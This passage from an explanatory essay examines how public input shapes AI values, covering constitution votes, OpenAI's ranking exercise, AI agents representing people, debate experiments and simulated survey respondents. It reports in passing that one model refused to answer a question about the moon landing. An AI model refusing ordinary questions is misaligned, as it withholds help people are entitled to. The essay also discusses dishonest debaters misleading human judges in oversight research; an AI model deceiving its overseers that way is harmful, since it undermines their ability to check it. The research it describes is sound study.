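and kept those above about 0.72. If 95% of A and 60% of B agree with a statement, it scores 0.57 and fails, even though about 83% of all participants agree with it (A was nearly two-thirds of the total). If 86% of each group agree, it scores 0.74 and passes. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* calls the process a kind of majority rule. The test is stricter than that, since no statement can pass without the support of at least 72% of each group, but a small minority with unusual views still has no way to get a principle adopted.

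The researchers made other choices that affected the result. They set the threshold so that the public constitution would contain 95 distinct ideas, as many as Anthropic's own. They also reworded each statement as an instruction, so "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

About half of the ideas in the public constitution matched those in Anthropic's, but the public one put more weight on objectivity and access for disabled people. Huang and colleagues trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same. The public model did about as well as the other in language and mathematics, and showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained the evidence that the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer. The public model also declined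 more often to give political opinions, and the opinions it gave were 2 to 3 points less similar to those of Americans of every political leaning.

Paid raters, rather than the participants, compared the two models and found no significant difference in helpfulness. On harmlessness, the models differed by 22 points on the Elo scale used for chess players, which means that one would win about 53% of comparisons. The paper labels this scale inconsistently, so it is unclear which model was rated more harmless. In 2024 Anthropic added a principle on disability rights from this project to the constitution for its Claude 3 models, but it did not replace its constitution with the public's.

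The votes show that Americans who had heard of generative AI broadly agreed about desirable traits. The votes are weaker evidence of what those people would want when the traits conflict. Hardly anyone opposes respect or honesty, but a chatbot sometimes has to choose between them, and participants didn't vote on how it should choose. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left such trade-offs to the model.

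### From rankings to a rule

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) tried to derive general rules from people's judgements of particular answers. About 1,000 people in 19 countries, all able to read English, each saw 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects. They ranked four possible answers to each prompt and explained their choices. OpenAI then had a language model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave.

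The participants' rankings and the model's agreed about 80% of the time. They differed most on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The agreement doesn't prove that the public supports the document. OpenAI notes that the model had already learned from data on human preferences, which might partly explain the agreement. Another model might also have interpreted the document differently.

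The company tried two ways to turn disagreements into new rules. In one, an AI model proposed changes and tested whether they brought its rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and proposed changes, and a model checked whether people's written reasons supported those changes. For one conversation, the researcher inferred that people would want an AI to respond to indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated method missed.

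OpenAI staff then decided which proposals to adopt. According to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a summary by a software vendor, one adopted change clarified that models could write political content for a broad audience, whatever the topic or politician. Many participants also wanted political content tailored to particular people, but OpenAI refused because of the risk of mass manipulation. A large share of participants supported allowing erotica for consenting adults, but OpenAI postponed that change.

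The refusal shows a limit of ranking answers one at a time. A participant might approve of each persuasive letter to a voter but oppose a system that writes ten million of them, so her rankings of individual letters don't show what she thinks of the system. OpenAI could have described the system to participants and asked what they thought of it, but it did not check its final proposals with them.

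A new rule also changes nothing for users until the company trains its models to follow it. OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values in October 2026. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that the company's current models did not yet fully reflect the new version.

### Agents that speak for people

In November 2026, Anthis, Burke and colleagues at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago tested whether AI agents could represent people in discussions of AI policy (*Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, 2026). They had 746 Americans try three procedures, each on a different topic. The task was to divide a budget among four priorities, such as limits on government surveillance and personal ownership of data. In one procedure, the participant discussed the budget with four AI agents. In another, an agent interviewed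 her and then took her place in the discussion. In the third, a single AI interviewed her and wrote the budget alone.

When participants compared the three procedures at the end, they gave average satisfaction scores of 7.6 out of 10 to speaking for themselves, 6.9 to being represented by agents and 6.1 to the single AI. By these scores, agents closed about 53% of the satisfaction gap between the single AI and speaking for oneself ((6.9 − 6.1) / (7.6 − 6.1)). The paper's headline figure is 68%, which matches a questionnaire filled in after each procedure. Most participants thought their agent had represented them accurately, but one felt that hers had been "steamrolled".

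People also changed their own budgets, by an average of 15.4 percentage points when they took part directly and 13.9 when an agent spoke for them. Surveys before and after the discussion would therefore have given developers different preferences to follow. The later answers may be better informed, but the arguments people heard came from AI agents.

People who are each represented by an AI agent can still have unequal influence. Anthis and colleagues ran 5,947 further discussions in which AI models also played the people being represented. The final budget was closer to what a simulated person wanted if she had told her agent to write longer messages, cooperate less or state her preferences in numbers. Agents also had more influence if they spoke later or ran on Claude Opus 5. About 80% of the human participants were moderately or extremely worried that someone could manipulate such a system.

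| Exercise | What participants did | What changed | Did they judge the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Wrote and voted on general principles | An experimental model, and one principle for Claude 3 | No, paid raters did |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Ranked answers to prompts | Wording in the Model Spec | No |
| Anthis and colleagues | Set a safety budget, directly or through an AI | No public model or policy | They compared the procedures, not an AI trained on their views |

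In *Beyond Preferences* (2026), people compared two constitutions that researchers had derived from human feedback. Of 102 responses, 20 favoured the constitution that put more emphasis on style, often because the respondent expected it to produce more direct answers. All 70 responses that mentioned safety, ethics or fairness favoured the other. But these people were judging a document, and a model trained on it might not behave as they expected.

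In *The urban right to AI* (2026), a study of the design of public space, participants compared a model's output before and after training on human preferences. Most modestly preferred the trained version. Two people who had joined after the workshops that set the criteria had no clear preference. The workshops may have taught the others what to look for, or the others may have liked what they helped to make. With only two latecomers, the difference could also be due to chance.

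### Endorsing a way to improve values

All these exercises collect the values people have now, but some people might prefer an AI to follow better ones. In 2023 Eric Landgren, Beth Barnes and Marius Hobbhahn published a survey of 1,000 Americans about which values to put into smarter-than-human assistants, government advisers and robots. The options included *reflection procedures*, which are ways to arrive at better values. The option closest to how developers choose an AI's values today came last. The researchers concluded that people may be open to AI that follows a reflection procedure.

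An earlier survey by the same three researchers examined whether people would support such a procedure even when it went against their own views. About 1,000 Americans considered procedures such as democratic votes, long reflection and debates between well-intentioned experts. They tended to support using the best of these to set policy in a future society whose members were better informed and better intentioned. This held even when they were told to assume that the procedure had reached a conclusion opposite to their own on a subject such as abortion.

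The second question is the better test because it asks people to imagine losing the debate. Someone who is sure that well-informed people would agree with her gives up nothing by endorsing a debate among them. Even when asked to imagine losing, though, she may picture experts whose arguments would persuade her, and so never consider the case where she hears them out and still thinks they are wrong.

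If she is sincere, her endorsement commits her to preferring an AI whose values come from that procedure over one whose values a company picked, all else being equal. She should also give the procedure's conclusions some weight when she dislikes them. She hasn't agreed to obey every conclusion, to let a particular company decide who counts as an expert, or to let an AI predict the outcome of a debate nobody has held and act on it.

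A survey respondent may also endorse decision procedures that conflict. Suppose a policy would make 60 people happier by 1 point each and 40 people less happy by 3 points each. It would pass a majority vote if everyone voted for their own happiness, but it would fail under a rule of maximising total happiness, because the gain is 60 points and the loss is 120. A respondent who approves of both methods has not said which should take priority when they conflict.

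### Experiments on the people who answer

Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell argued in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) that developers need experiments on people as well as on machines. If an AI learns values by asking questions, its success depends on how well people answer. People are biased, lack information and find some questions too hard. Developers might help them, for example by having two AI systems argue opposite sides while a person judges. Better algorithms alone can't settle whether that would improve the person's answers or help the more persuasive liar, because it depends on human psychology.

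They also pointed out that researchers can study debate without waiting for advanced AI. Two people who know a subject can take the machines' place and debate in front of someone who doesn't. Several teams have since tried this. In 2020 Barnes and Paul Christiano reported a serious difficulty. A dishonest debater could build an argument so long and tangled that an honest opponent knew it was wrong but could not show the judge where the error was.

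Later results were more encouraging. In a 2023 experiment at New York University, judges answered questions about stories they had not read, with help from people who had. The judges were right 84% of the time after a debate, and 74% of the time when they heard from only one adviser, who argued for the wrong answer in half the cases. In 2024 Akbir Khan and his colleagues used language models as the debaters, and human judges got 88% of answers right, compared with 60% without help.

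These experiments worked because each question had a correct answer in the text. A question like "How much honesty should an AI give up to be kind?" has no such answer. Researchers can check whether people's answers become more stable after a debate, or whether people stand by them a year later, but they can't check whether the debate made people more accurate without first deciding what accuracy would mean. So Irving and Askell's programme has made progress on whether people can judge facts with help, and much less on whether help improves their judgements about values.

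### Simulated respondents

Surveying people is slow, so some researchers have tried asking a language model to answer as a particular person would. In 2024 Joon Sung Park and his colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each and gave the transcripts to a model. Its answers to questions from the General Social Survey matched the participants' own about 69% of the time. When the participants took the survey again two weeks later, they matched their first answers about 81% of the time. The well-known claim that the simulations were 85% accurate comes from dividing 69% by 81%.

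The simulations matched people less well on choices with real money at stake. After a similar adjustment, their decisions in five economic games correlated at about 0.66 with those of the people they imitated. The long interviews gave no clear advantage over a basic description of each person. In Ellis and Huang's test with paid gambles, an AI agent that knew nothing about a person was only nine points less accurate than one that had seen that person's earlier choices.

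High accuracy can therefore come mostly from predicting what people usually do. A team at Columbia University tested this in 2025 with 19 new studies of people and their simulated "twins". Across 164 outcomes, the correlation between a person's answer and their twin's averaged only about 0.2. A twin that predicts the nurse would keep working will often be right, because most workers say they would, but it may not help identify the workers who would stop.

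Agents representing simulated people may also agree too easily. Anthis and colleagues first had such agents write rules for large groups of AI systems. All 1,000 discussions ended at the earliest possible point because the agents already agreed. To get any lasting disagreement, the researchers had to switch the task to dividing a budget, where more for one priority means less for another.

Even a very accurate simulation is not a new observation of the person. Let *D* be everything the model knows about the nurse, such as an interview, *V* her values and *S* the answer the model gives in her name. The model can't see *V*. It computes *S* from *D*, from what it has learned about other people, and perhaps from some random noise. So for any two possibilities about her values,

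P(*S* | *V*₁, *D*) = P(*S* | *V*₂, *D*),

and the likelihood ratio is 1. An adviser that has already drawn the right conclusion from the interview should not change its mind when the simulation agrees. Running the simulation a thousand times doesn't help either, because all thousand answers come from the same interview.

A simulation may still reveal something in the interview that the adviser missed, or help a researcher find confusing questions before a real survey. But only the nurse can say whether she has changed her mind since the interview.

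### Evidence and consent

Developers can use a survey to learn what people value or to get their permission, and a survey that suits one purpose may not suit the other. A smoker who votes for a ban on smoking in restaurants may go on smoking wherever he can. His vote is a poor predictor of his behaviour, but officials still have to count it. Likewise, somebody who would buy a car that puts her safety above everyone else's is entitled to vote for a law against such cars.

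An analyst who treats survey answers as evidence may scale them down for exaggeration or give less weight to those that share a cause. An official counting votes can't make such adjustments, even if a voter changed her mind last week or her whole family votes the same way. A simulated answer might be acceptable as a forecast, but it isn't a vote unless the person being simulated has authorised the system to vote for her.

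People give permission only if they know what they are agreeing to, can refuse, and their refusal makes a difference. OpenAI set a similar standard in 2023, when it offered grants for experiments in democratic input. According to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI creates team to inform AI models with public input*, the company defined a democratic process as one in which a broadly representative group exchanges views and ultimately decides the outcome. Its 2025 exercise did not meet that definition, because participants ranked answers individually and OpenAI made the decisions, but it was still useful as a consultation. OpenAI may have been right to refuse tailored political content, but it could not have done so if the participants had made the decisions.

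The 2023 project with Anthropic gave participants more control, since a formula applied to their votes selected the principles. But those principles applied only to an experimental model, and the company could still ignore the result.

Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, proposes that a council of 100 randomly selected Americans spend three months learning about AI and then choose three constitutions from a list of candidates. Developers that wanted federal contracts would have to train a model on one of the three, which would make the public's decision hard for companies to ignore.

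This council would measure public opinion less accurately than an ordinary poll. With 100 members, its margin of error would be about 10 percentage points either way, compared with 3 for a poll of 1,000, and after three months of training the members would no longer think like the people they were drawn from. Neither fact weakens the council's authority. A jury of twelve is also a very poor sample of public opinion, but courts accept its verdict because the law gives it the power to decide.

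The council's authority would come from American law, but the same models serve people in many other countries. A developer could survey users in Kenya to learn much about what they value, but could not claim that they had agreed to a constitution chosen by 100 Americans.
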